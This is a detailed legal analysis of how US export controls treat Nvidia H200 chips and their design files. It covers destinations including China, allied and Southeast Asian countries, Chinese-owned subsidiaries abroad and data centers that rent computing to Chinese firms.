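The rule's wording strongly suggests that files for making the H200 do not get the same case-by-case review as the chip itself. Nvidia might argue that they should, because the H200 passes both performance tests.

The license requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) applies to "items", which in the EAR means commodities, software and technology. The case-by-case policy applies only to "commodities", which the EAR define as "any article, material, or supply except technology and software". The next sentence of the policy puts "all other applications" for China under a presumption of denial, which includes applications for 3E001 technology, regardless of the performance of the chip it describes.

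The rest of the rule fits this reading. Its criteria cannot sensibly be applied to a layout file, which has no TPP or memory bandwidth of its own, no speed for a laboratory to measure, and no unit sales in China to limit to half of those in the United States. BIS titled the new application requirements "AI commodities". It also changed § 744.23, a parallel end-use rule, to allow case-by-case review, but only for applications that meet the same criteria.

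There is a little room for doubt because A&O Shearman, in a later summary of the policy since November, writes that BIS reviews "certain lower-performance items" for China case by case. If BIS had replaced "commodities" with "items", Nvidia's argument would be much stronger. But law firms often use "items" loosely to mean chips, and a decision to consider allowing chip designs to go to China would have been the most surprising part of the November rule. Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight report no such decision in their detailed accounts, though both accounts discuss software and technology elsewhere.

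The presumption applies even to transfers within Nvidia. If the company emailed the H200's layout to its own office in Shanghai, it would be exporting 3E001 technology to China, and the policy has no exception for offices with an American parent company. When the press reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned a new research center in Shanghai, the company said it was not sending chip designs to China to be modified.

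The same wording may exclude the H200's driver from the case-by-case policy, because the driver is software. This depends on whether the driver is a .z item, which is unclear. If it is, BIS could license the chip while presuming to deny the driver needed to run it. License Exception Technology and Software Unrestricted (TSU) probably solves most of this problem. It covers the minimum software needed to install and operate lawfully exported equipment, along with corrections of errors, but it may not cover a later driver that makes the chip faster.

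### Why no exception helps with the design

License Exception TSU does not cover design files, because operating a chip does not require its layout. The other exceptions an exporter might consider do not apply either, for different reasons.

License Exception Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR) allows exports of some technology to friendly countries if the recipient promises in writing not to pass it on. China is not one of those countries. TSR also applies only when national security is the sole reason for the license requirement, and the H200's files require a license for reasons of regional stability. License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) covers exports to allies and partners in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which do not include China. Entries 3D001 and 3E001 also exclude software and technology for 3A090 chips from both exceptions.

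The two license exceptions that BIS wrote for advanced chips both apply to China. Under Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), an exporter tells BIS about a planned shipment and, as Mondaq explains, waits 25 days for clearance. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) requires no notice and covers D:1 and D:4 countries, as well as transfers within China. In April 2024 BIS added ACA to § 740.2, which limits the exceptions exporters may use for advanced computing items. Both exceptions cover finished chips and products containing them, but neither lists 3D001 (software) or 3E001 (technology).

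Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, which puts it in 3A090.a. Nvidia did not design or market it for data centers, so NAC could in principle let an exporter send the card to China after notifying BIS. But Nvidia would need a license to send the card's circuit code there, and BIS would presumptively refuse the license.

### High-bandwidth memory: approval for foreign-owned plants

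BIS treats some chip know-how bound for China less strictly. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip, to its control list as 3A090.c. Each of the H200's six stacks delivers about 800 gigabytes per second from a little over 100 square millimeters, or roughly 7 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which is above the threshold of 2.

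Under § 742.6(b)(10)(ii), BIS presumes approval when the recipient has neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and presumes denial for all other recipients. The policy applies to "items", so it covers production technology as well as high-bandwidth memory. A South Korean memory maker with a plant in China could expect a license to receive American technology for making the memory there, while a Chinese competitor could expect a refusal.

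The table shows how BIS reviews exports from the United States to recipients in China, assuming that an H200 exporter meets the January conditions.

| Export | To a Chinese-owned company | To a foreign-owned plant |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chip | Case by case | Case by case |
| Design files or software for making the H200 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| High-bandwidth memory, shipped separately | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval |
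| Technology or software for making that memory | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval |

BIS probably made an allowance for foreign-owned plants because the leading memory makers are South Korean and American, and some already had factories in China. A flat refusal would have hurt allied companies whose cooperation BIS wanted. No comparable group of foreign companies makes chips like the H200 in China, so BIS had less reason to make the same allowance for designs for those chips.

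A Chinese company may be able to buy an H200 with 4,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but under the memory rule it faces a presumption of denial if it orders its six memory stacks on their own. Loose stacks would be more useful to Chinese chipmakers, who could attach them to their own processors.

### What BIS has licensed and what has arrived

Export licenses are normally confidential, but House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release license records for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The committee announced the release on 19 November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000.

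Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* gives the amounts that four of the buyers sought. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting those amounts from the totals.

| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All others | About 2.25 million | About 607,000 |

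The 50% cap alone would have blocked much of this demand. To ship all 3.4 million chips, Nvidia and AMD would have had to sell American users 6.8 million of the same two products, which is probably more than they ever have. Even shipping the approved 879,000 requires about 1.76 million American sales.

The records begin in December, a month before the new rule. If BIS approved any of these licenses that month, it did so while the presumption of denial still applied. Presumptions of denial are policies that officials can set aside, including the one that protects the H200's design files.

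Chips approved for sale to China were not always shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries carry the label "Approved, not shipped". Outlook India reports that by May about ten Chinese companies had clearance but none had received a chip. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

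Beijing was part of the obstacle. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, because if all those chips had counted as sold in that quarter, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of their usual price. Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of them as sales. The EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already been exported.

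The released records concern chips, and none of the press accounts of them mentions a license for 3D001 software or 3E001 technology.

### The argument over selling the chip

Kessler defended the opening in January by saying that controls should change as technology does, and that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese rivals. On this view, every H200 sold to a Chinese company takes a sale from Huawei and keeps Chinese engineers writing programs for Nvidia's hardware.

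Critics mainly object that the chips can serve the military purposes BIS named in 2022. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military, and together they received 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

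The Commerce Department replies that the January rule added significant security requirements, and Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The timing also weakens part of the complaint. According to Business Today, the Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, but it listed the other three only briefly in February 2026 and then again in June, after BIS had approved their licenses. Tencent's approval is harder for the department to defend, because BIS granted the request in full at least a year after the Pentagon listed the company.

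The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the January rule looks much like the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected. Unlike a sliding scale, though, the rule's ceiling of 21,000 does not rise automatically, so the gap between what China can buy and what American companies use will widen each year unless BIS raises the ceiling.

Beijing's behavior supports both sides to some extent. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. If Chinese officials restrict H200s to protect domestic chipmakers, they apparently agree with Huang that American chips would hold those companies back. But the United States cannot do much to keep China dependent on American chips if China declines to buy them.

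### Why guard the design more strictly than the chip

BIS did not explain in January why it left software and technology out, but the best reason for doing so holds whether or not the chip should be sold. Supporters of the sales want Chinese companies to keep buying from Nvidia. Giving those companies the means to make an H200 would have the opposite effect, so Kessler's and Huang's arguments for the sales don't support licensing the design.

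BIS can also limit how many chips it approves. For example, it can approve 75,000 for Alibaba instead of 950,000, and it can stop approving them next year. It can't limit a design file this way, because the recipient can copy the file and use it for as many chips as a foundry will make. If relations worsened, Nvidia could stop shipping H200s in November, but it couldn't take back a design file. The recipient could also use the methods in the design to develop newer chips after the original is outdated.

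Some of the files would help China more than others. The H200's layout would help least, because it fits only TSMC's 4N process and a Chinese foundry could not manufacture the chip directly from it. The architecture specification and the circuit code would be more useful, since engineers could adapt them to another process, but Huawei and other Chinese companies already design data-center AI chips. TSMC's process recipe would help most, because manufacturing is the harder problem for these companies and China has not solved it.

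Selling an H200 reveals only part of its design, although another reply is that the sale already gives the design away. A laboratory can strip the chip layer by layer and photograph its circuits, but this is a huge task for a processor with 80 billion transistors, and it recovers the shapes without the engineers' code, test programs or reasons for their choices. BIS has also tried to make the work harder by controlling software that extracts layout data from such images, under entry 3D907. Under § 742.6 in the eCFR, BIS reviews applications to send that software to China with a presumption of denial.

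The more serious challenge is that chips are useful sooner than designs. A company with 10,000 H200s can train a model with them this year, whereas a company with the blueprint needs a foundry, memory and probably several years before it has anything to run. Someone who expects the next two or three years to decide the competition in AI should worry more about the chips, and could reasonably think that BIS has its priorities backwards. But that is a reason to tighten the rule on chips, not to relax the one on designs. Blocking exports of the design costs the United States very little, because Nvidia does not want to sell it, while blocking exports of the chip costs Nvidia billions of dollars in sales.

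## Sending it to allies, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Outside China, Nvidia can often send the same files without asking BIS. Suppose it sends the H200's architecture specification, circuit code and layout file to an engineering firm in each of Germany, Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Malaysia. None has a parent company in China or another embargoed country, is on a restricted list or plans a prohibited end use. Since 19 November 2026, these transfers have been treated as follows.

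| Firm in | Country group | License needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A:1 and A:5 | No | None needed |
| Taiwan | A:6 | No | None needed |
| India | A:5 | No | None needed |
| United Arab Emirates | A:5 (D:4 until July 2026) | Yes, unless BIS has approved every recipient | Presumption of approval |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Yes, though an exception may apply | Presumption of approval |
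| Malaysia | No A or D group | Yes, unless the recipient has a US parent or an exception applies | Case by case |

The country groups explain only part of this. The Vietnamese firm can expect a license even though BIS lists Vietnam as a country of national security concern. The Malaysian firm gets no presumption of approval, although Malaysia is in no D group. The UAE has the same A:5 status as Germany but still needs a license. The pattern is odd because BIS set country rules in 2023, replaced them in 2025 with a worldwide rule that it then declined to enforce, and in 2026 returned to the 2023 rules and added six countries by name.

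Taiwan's place in the table matters most to Nvidia because TSMC cannot make the H200 without the chip's layout. The doubt about EUV mask data applies to Taiwan as it does to Japan.

The files also remain subject to the EAR after they arrive. If the German firm forwards them to a subcontractor in Malaysia, it is reexporting 3E001 technology and needs a license, even though Nvidia needed none to send the files to Germany.

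### The map of October 2023

In October 2023 BIS applied its controls to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* notes that Cyprus, then in D:5, was excluded because it was also in A:6. The article lists 22 countries that were covered because they were in D:1 or D:4, including Vietnam, Pakistan, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and four other Gulf states.

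BIS had made these groups for other purposes. Group D:4 is about missile technology, and a country's missile record is a poor guide to whether AI chips sent there will end up in China. Reusing the groups was quick, and it spared BIS from publicly naming friendly governments as a smuggling risk. But the groups left out Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, so non-Chinese companies in all four could buy H200s, or receive the H200's design, without a license. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), these four countries then regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

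### The AI Diffusion Rule: a license for everywhere

In its last week, the Biden administration replaced license requirements for selected countries with a worldwide requirement. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

The rule split the 3A090 entry into two bands. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), items in the top band, 3A090.a, needed a license for every destination in the world, while those in the lower band, 3A090.b, still needed one only for the destinations set in 2023. The same split applied to related software and technology, including design files. Files for the H200 would have needed a license for all six firms in the table, while files for a 3A090.b chip would have needed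 one only for those in the UAE and Vietnam.

BIS did not make the change consistently across its list. The license table in 3E001 kept the D groups, so an exporter who read only that table would have concluded that the H200's layout could go to India freely, which § 742.6 contradicted.

The rule also sorted the world into three groups. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the outline:

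- Eighteen allies and partners could receive unlimited quantities. Germany and Taiwan were among them.
- Companies in 23 arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, as did companies with headquarters there.
- Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, which it could double by giving the United States security commitments. India, the UAE, Vietnam and Malaysia all fell here.

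At 15,832 TPP each, 790 million TPP is about 49,900 H200s, or nearly 100,000 after doubling. BIS would presume approval up to the allocation.

An allocation measured in TPP can limit shipments of chips but not transfers of a layout file, which has no TPP. If BIS had licensed an Indian firm to receive the H200's layout, the transfer would have used none of India's 790 million TPP. The firm could then have ordered chips from a foundry in Taiwan, and those chips would have counted against the allocation only when they were shipped to India. BIS could count them then because the rule also expanded the foreign direct product rule, making foreign-made 3A090 chips with the required American input subject to the EAR anywhere in the world.

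### Which exceptions covered the files

The worldwide requirement would have stopped ordinary business, including Nvidia's own with TSMC, without exceptions. The rule created three.

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) allowed exports to the 18 allies and partners without a license. It probably covered design files, though the law firms' summaries don't make this obvious. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes it as an exception for "advanced computing chips". The other Mondaq article says the allies could receive all "Advanced AI Chip Items", which it defines to include related software and technology. The second account is more precise because it defines its term.

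License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) allows fewer uses than AIA but covers more countries. It applies to "eligible items" going to private companies anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, if no parent company is headquartered in those places and the items are for developing, producing or storing such items. Since "items" normally includes software and technology, and a company can hardly develop or produce a chip without them, ACM very likely covers design files. It would have mattered most to chip companies with engineers in India, where they could not use AIA.

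The third, Low Processing Performance, allowed each customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s. That limit applies to hardware and can't sensibly be applied to a file. The rule's two authorizations for trusted data center operators also dealt with hardware. One required an American or allied operator to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

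The rule would probably have changed little for Nvidia's files, because AIA or ACM would have covered nearly every transfer Nvidia wanted to make. The hard cases were companies in the middle group that wanted the design for some other purpose, and governments, which cannot use ACM.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

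According to Covington, BIS in practice enforced the destination requirement for 3A090.a items as it had stood before January 2025, returning to the 2023 map. The controls on companies with Chinese parents continued everywhere, as BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that exporters had been unsure whether those controls had lapsed too.

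The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided on 12 May 2026 that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress, which can cancel it by passing a joint resolution. The act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement of general applicability and future effect that implements law or sets policy. BIS's announcement fits that definition well because it released every exporter from a published requirement until further notice. BIS might have answered that it was only instructing its own staff, but the act exempts internal procedures only if they do not substantially affect the rights of outsiders.

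A GAO decision does not cancel anything, and BIS carried on as before. Still, the decision points to a weakness in governing by announcement. A company that emailed the H200's circuit code to an Indian firm in early 2026 without a license or an exception acted in line with a press release but against the wording of § 742.6. BIS is very unlikely to pursue such a company, but its protection came from an official's instruction, which he could have withdrawn.

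In July 2026 BIS used the AI Diffusion Rule even though it was not enforcing it. BIS wanted to reward the UAE for its military partnership by moving it into A:5, and the press release mentions the UAE's support for "Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the war on Iran. Under the 2023 map, the move would have freed the UAE from the chip requirement, because A:5 membership cancels a D listing. Covington explains that BIS avoided this by relying on the worldwide requirement, which was still in the text, and by adding the UAE to the paragraph on 3A090.b chips. For about four months, then, BIS applied a provision to the UAE that it ignored for India, so its November statement that the rule "has never been enforced" is slightly overstated.

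The Remote Access Rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and BIS issued, ended the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. BIS kept ACM and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule but removed the country groups, the allocations and the data center authorizations.

### What the regulations require now

With the worldwide requirement gone, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) again requires a license only for certain destinations, both for the chips and for the 3D001 software and 3E001 technology used to make them. Those destinations are the countries covered in 2023, the UAE, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to A&O Shearman, BIS reviews applications for D:1 and D:4 countries and the UAE under a presumption of approval. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) estimates that exports to about 40 countries needed a license before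 November, and that the rule added five more.

For Vietnam, Nvidia therefore has to apply for a license or rely on ACM, and would normally succeed. A Vietnamese contractor working on part of a chip for Nvidia fits ACM's terms well, since it is a private company doing development work. The presumption of approval does not guarantee a license, however. BIS adopted it mainly with chip sales in mind, and officials would probably examine an application to transfer the complete design of an H200 much more closely.

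The rule has a 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way when it took effect. This helps with servers being shipped by sea, but does little for technology sent by email, which arrives almost immediately.

### The Emirati list

The July rule created a list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740, of parties that can receive advanced computing items in the UAE without a license. According to Covington, the list consists of the UAE government, the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI). Every ultimate consignee and end user in a transaction must be on the list.

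The UAE companies G42 and Core42 will lose their places on 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies by then. Other companies can ask to join by requesting an advisory opinion, which the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The engineering firm in the table would have to request an advisory opinion or apply for an ordinary license.

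It is less certain whether a listed company could receive the H200's design files as well as the chips. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Upgrades The UAE To Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) gives only hardware entries and their .z paragraphs as examples of what the exemption covers. But the wording that Covington quotes lets approved parties receive "the items covered" by the license requirement, which include software and technology, so G42 could get the files on that reading. That looks doubtful given the purpose of the July rule, which carried out an agreement about building data centers in the UAE. An exporter would be wise to ask BIS first.

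### The five added countries

BIS gave the same reason, the risk of diversion, for adding all five countries. Import figures partly explain the addition of the four in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips were renting them in nearby data centers, a practice the rule addresses with a separate control on remote access. This explanation does not fit Brazil. The Philippines is the largest Southeast Asian country still outside the license requirement.

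Like Morrison Foerster, Holland & Knight reads the five-country requirement as covering related software and technology, while WilmerHale mentions only chips and the servers that contain them. The broader reading is much stronger. Although the rule's summary refers to "advanced semiconductors", its more detailed explanation uses "items", and BIS placed the five countries in the paragraph of § 742.6 that has long listed the software and technology alongside the chips. Nvidia should therefore assume that it needs a license or an exception to email the H200's layout to a Malaysian-owned firm.

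National Law Review lists what BIS will weigh in its case-by-case review: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how good the country's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. The last two depend on the government, so a Malaysian firm cannot improve them itself. BIS presumably wants firms to complain to their governments. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list.

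An exporter that relies on the exemption for recipients with a US headquarters or parent must file a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS evidently designed the form for chips, so a company reporting that it sent a layout file would have to decide what to enter under quantity.

Under the exemption, Nvidia could send the H200's circuit code to a subsidiary in Singapore without a license and report the transfer. Sending the same code to a subsidiary in Hanoi would require a license or ACM, because the exemption does not cover D:1 countries such as Vietnam.

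ACM also remains available for the five countries in some circumstances, according to National Law Review. Malaysia has a large chip packaging and testing industry, and a Malaysian-owned packaging company that needed the H200's test program would be an obvious user. Read literally, ACM might even cover a Malaysian company that wanted the H200's files to design a rival chip, since that is also development. BIS would then have its main chance to intervene later, when a foundry came to make the chip. The November rule also tightened the controls at that stage.

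### Whether to license the whole world

The main argument for a worldwide requirement is that chips move through whichever countries the rules leave out. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule was a response to earlier controls, which left out many destinations through which controlled technology could reach countries of concern. Adding countries to a list by name tends to happen too late. BIS took three years after the 2023 map to add Malaysia, and a reseller who can no longer use Malaysia can try the Philippines. Under a worldwide requirement with generous exceptions, BIS would at least have a record of large sales everywhere, and could withdraw an exception as soon as a country's imports looked suspicious.

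Opponents emphasize the harm to companies and countries that are not involved in smuggling. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS also complained that the rule had damaged relations with countries it relegated to "second-tier" status. The European Union had good reason to object, because only ten of its 27 members were among the 18 favored countries. A company in Munich could have bought chips without limit while one in Warsaw drew on a national allocation, although both are in the EU's single market. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes a European Commission spokesperson describing the EU as "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not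 a security risk".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for AI. Nvidia and AMD argued that those countries would turn to China instead. That argument was weaker than it sounded, because in the following year companies asked to ship 3.4 million American chips to China, which suggests that Chinese manufacturers could not meet demand at home, let alone in India or Brazil. The argument may become stronger as Chinese output grows.

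The Southeast Asian import boom partly supports the case for worldwide licensing. Its advocates were right that the 2023 country coverage had a gap, and BIS has conceded this by adding the five countries. But much of the activity in that gap seems to have been the renting of computing power, which a license requirement based on where a chip is shipped does not restrict unless BIS attaches conditions on who may use the chip. The November rule restricts renting directly, which pleased some of those who want tougher controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the rule "an important step".

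Almost all of this debate was about chips, and the arguments change when the export is a chip design. One leaked copy is enough to do the damage, so the amount a country receives, on which the allocations were based, hardly matters. Designs also have few legitimate recipients. Nvidia sends its layouts to TSMC, contractors and its own engineers, and guards them closely for commercial reasons, so a worldwide license requirement would mostly make it document transfers it already controls.

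The case for requiring export licenses worldwide is stronger for companies that sell designs. An American startup might license the circuit code of a powerful AI processor core to any customer who pays, and it has less reason than Nvidia to worry about what a customer in Manila or Warsaw does with it. Today the startup needs no export license to send the code to either city, provided it has no reason to suspect a Chinese parent company or a prohibited use.

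## Sending it to a Chinese-owned company in a third country

Suppose the Shenzhen chip designer instead asks Nvidia to send the H200's files to its subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia would now need a license even if a Singaporean family owned the subsidiary, because Singapore is one of the five countries that BIS added in November.

BIS reviews applications for Singaporean companies case by case, but since 2023 it has applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. It uses the stricter policy when both apply, so a Chinese-owned company in Singapore faces a presumption of denial.

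Before November, the 2023 country-based controls did not cover Singapore because it belongs to none of the three D groups. For a Chinese-owned company there, BIS could rely only on the location of the parent's headquarters. The same is still true of Chinese-owned companies in Germany, Japan or Taiwan.

### The headquarters test

BIS extended the chip controls beyond China in October 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the aim as stopping Chinese firms from securing chips "through their foreign subsidiaries and branches". From 17 November 2023, § 744.23(a)(3) required a license for advanced chips and computers going anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. Because the ultimate parent counts, a license is still required when a Shenzhen company owns its Singapore subsidiary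 through a Dutch holding company.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for 3A090.a items, including the H200, into a paragraph of § 742.6 that required a license for every country, so BIS had little use for a separate test. But in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, and the old test was now part of one of those requirements.

An exporter could argue that selling an H200 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore required no license, because § 744.23 no longer covered the chip and § 742.6 covered it only through a worldwide requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. That result would have been absurd, since the subsidiary would still have needed a license for weaker 3A090.b chips, whose test BIS had left in § 744.23. Mondaq had read the May announcement the other way, listing the controls on companies with a parent in China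 among those BIS had no plans to change. Still, exporters asked BIS whether they needed a license.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS said it had suspended only what the AI Diffusion Rule introduced, and the headquarters test was 14 months older than that rule. It argued that moving the test to another section had not made it new, so exporters had needed licenses for Chinese-owned companies all along.

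This is a sound reading of the May 2025 announcement, though BIS took more than a year to offer it. The guidance also told bona fide data center operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of it, a reassurance that became important in November.

### Whether the test covers design files

The test clearly covers the H200 itself. For the layout and circuit code, the answer has changed with the location of the test.

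In describing the 2023 control, BIS gives only chips, computers and .z items as examples, and Holland & Knight calls § 744.23(a)(3) a control on hardware. The paragraph in § 742.6 that took over the test in January 2025 also listed the software and technology. For 22 months, the written requirement therefore covered files sent to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, but BIS based its continued enforcement on the 2023 control, which apparently did not cover such files.

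The November rule removed the worldwide requirement from § 742.6, and lawyers again cite § 744.23(a)(3) as the source of the headquarters test. The likely position is now this:

| Chinese-owned company in | H200 chips | H200 design files |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | License needed | License needed, because of the country |
| Vietnam | License needed | License needed, because of the country |
| Germany | License needed, because of the parent | Probably not, unless the files are going on to China |

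The last cell looks like an oversight, since BIS presumes it will deny a license to send the same files to the parent in Shenzhen. Nvidia could make little use of the gap, because a design office usually shares its work with its parent. The German subsidiary would need a reexport license to forward the layout to Shenzhen, and if Nvidia knows that the subsidiary will forward it, Nvidia is exporting to China. A company that wants to rely on the gap should ask BIS first.

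The move back to § 744.23 also helps suppliers that a customer has deceived. Under that section's general prohibition, a supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the relevant end use or end user, a condition § 742.6 did not have. But knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask who owns the buyer.

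### Renting the chips instead

If the Shenzhen company wants to train an AI model, it can rent time on someone else's chips over the internet, so it may not need to own an H200 or see its design.

For example, Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Shanghai startup INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The chips were in 32 Nvidia GB200 racks, in a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought them only after it had found its Chinese customer. INF Tech did not own the chips, and none of them went to China.

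BIS wrote § 744.24 for such arrangements. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold.

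National Law Review (2026) estimates the new threshold at 95 eight-chip servers, or five GB200 racks. INF Tech's 32 racks would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, which its critics thought too strict, would have let each customer buy more than twice that threshold every year without a license.

It is less clear whether BIS adds Chinese tenants together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H200s in one data center, each has 1.6 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. WilmerHale describes counting the access that covered companies receive at a data center, which suggests adding them up, while National Law Review (2026) refers to access for "a company". A supplier would be wise to add them up. It must also treat separate sites as one if the operator has linked them to share work, so an operator can't lower the count by splitting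 1,000 chips between two linked buildings.

Section 744.24 also covers the software and technology associated with the chips, whereas the headquarters test probably covers only hardware. A data center would hardly ever receive the H200's layout, but it would receive other software and technology for the chip. Suppose a data center in Osaka rents 800 H200s to Alibaba, and Nvidia wants to send the data center a complete service manual for the servers, which falls under 4E001. Nvidia may already need a license or an exception for Japan, depending on how the server is classified. Under § 744.24 it needs a license either way, because BIS allows no license exceptions there. If the H200's driver is a .z item, each driver update also requires a license.

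BIS reviews these applications case by case, so a Chinese company that wants to rent 1,000 H200s in Singapore has a better chance than one that wants its own subsidiary there to buy them. The rule also exempts computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption would suit an online retailer or a company such as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, as long as it never uses the same chips to train a chatbot.

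The control does not cover data centers inside the United States because chips installed there have not been exported, according to National Law Review. The Shenzhen company could therefore rent chips in Virginia that it cannot rent freely in Johor. One argument for this is that the government can monitor American operators more easily, but the rule does not stop Chinese companies from using large numbers of advanced chips.

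### What a supplier has to find out

BIS now expects a chip supplier to learn about its customer's customers, whom it usually doesn't know, as well as its customer. Under a note to § 744.24, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls one of them. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

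The tenant need not be Chinese. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the control also applies when a tenant from elsewhere is training models for a D:5 company, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (SI stands for "super intelligence", BIS's current term for AI.) The first two situations are straightforward. For example, a Japanese startup that rents 1,000 H200s to train a model under contract to Baidu is acting as a front, even if it doesn't intend to. The third is much broader and, read literally, could cover a German developer that trains a model for its own purposes and later licenses it to one Chinese customer. BIS probably did not intend that, but a data center's lawyers can't be sure.

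A supplier that ships without a license must tell the data center that it will need authorization if it later rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies. After delivery, the responsibility falls on whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that American-owned data centers abroad are not exempt.

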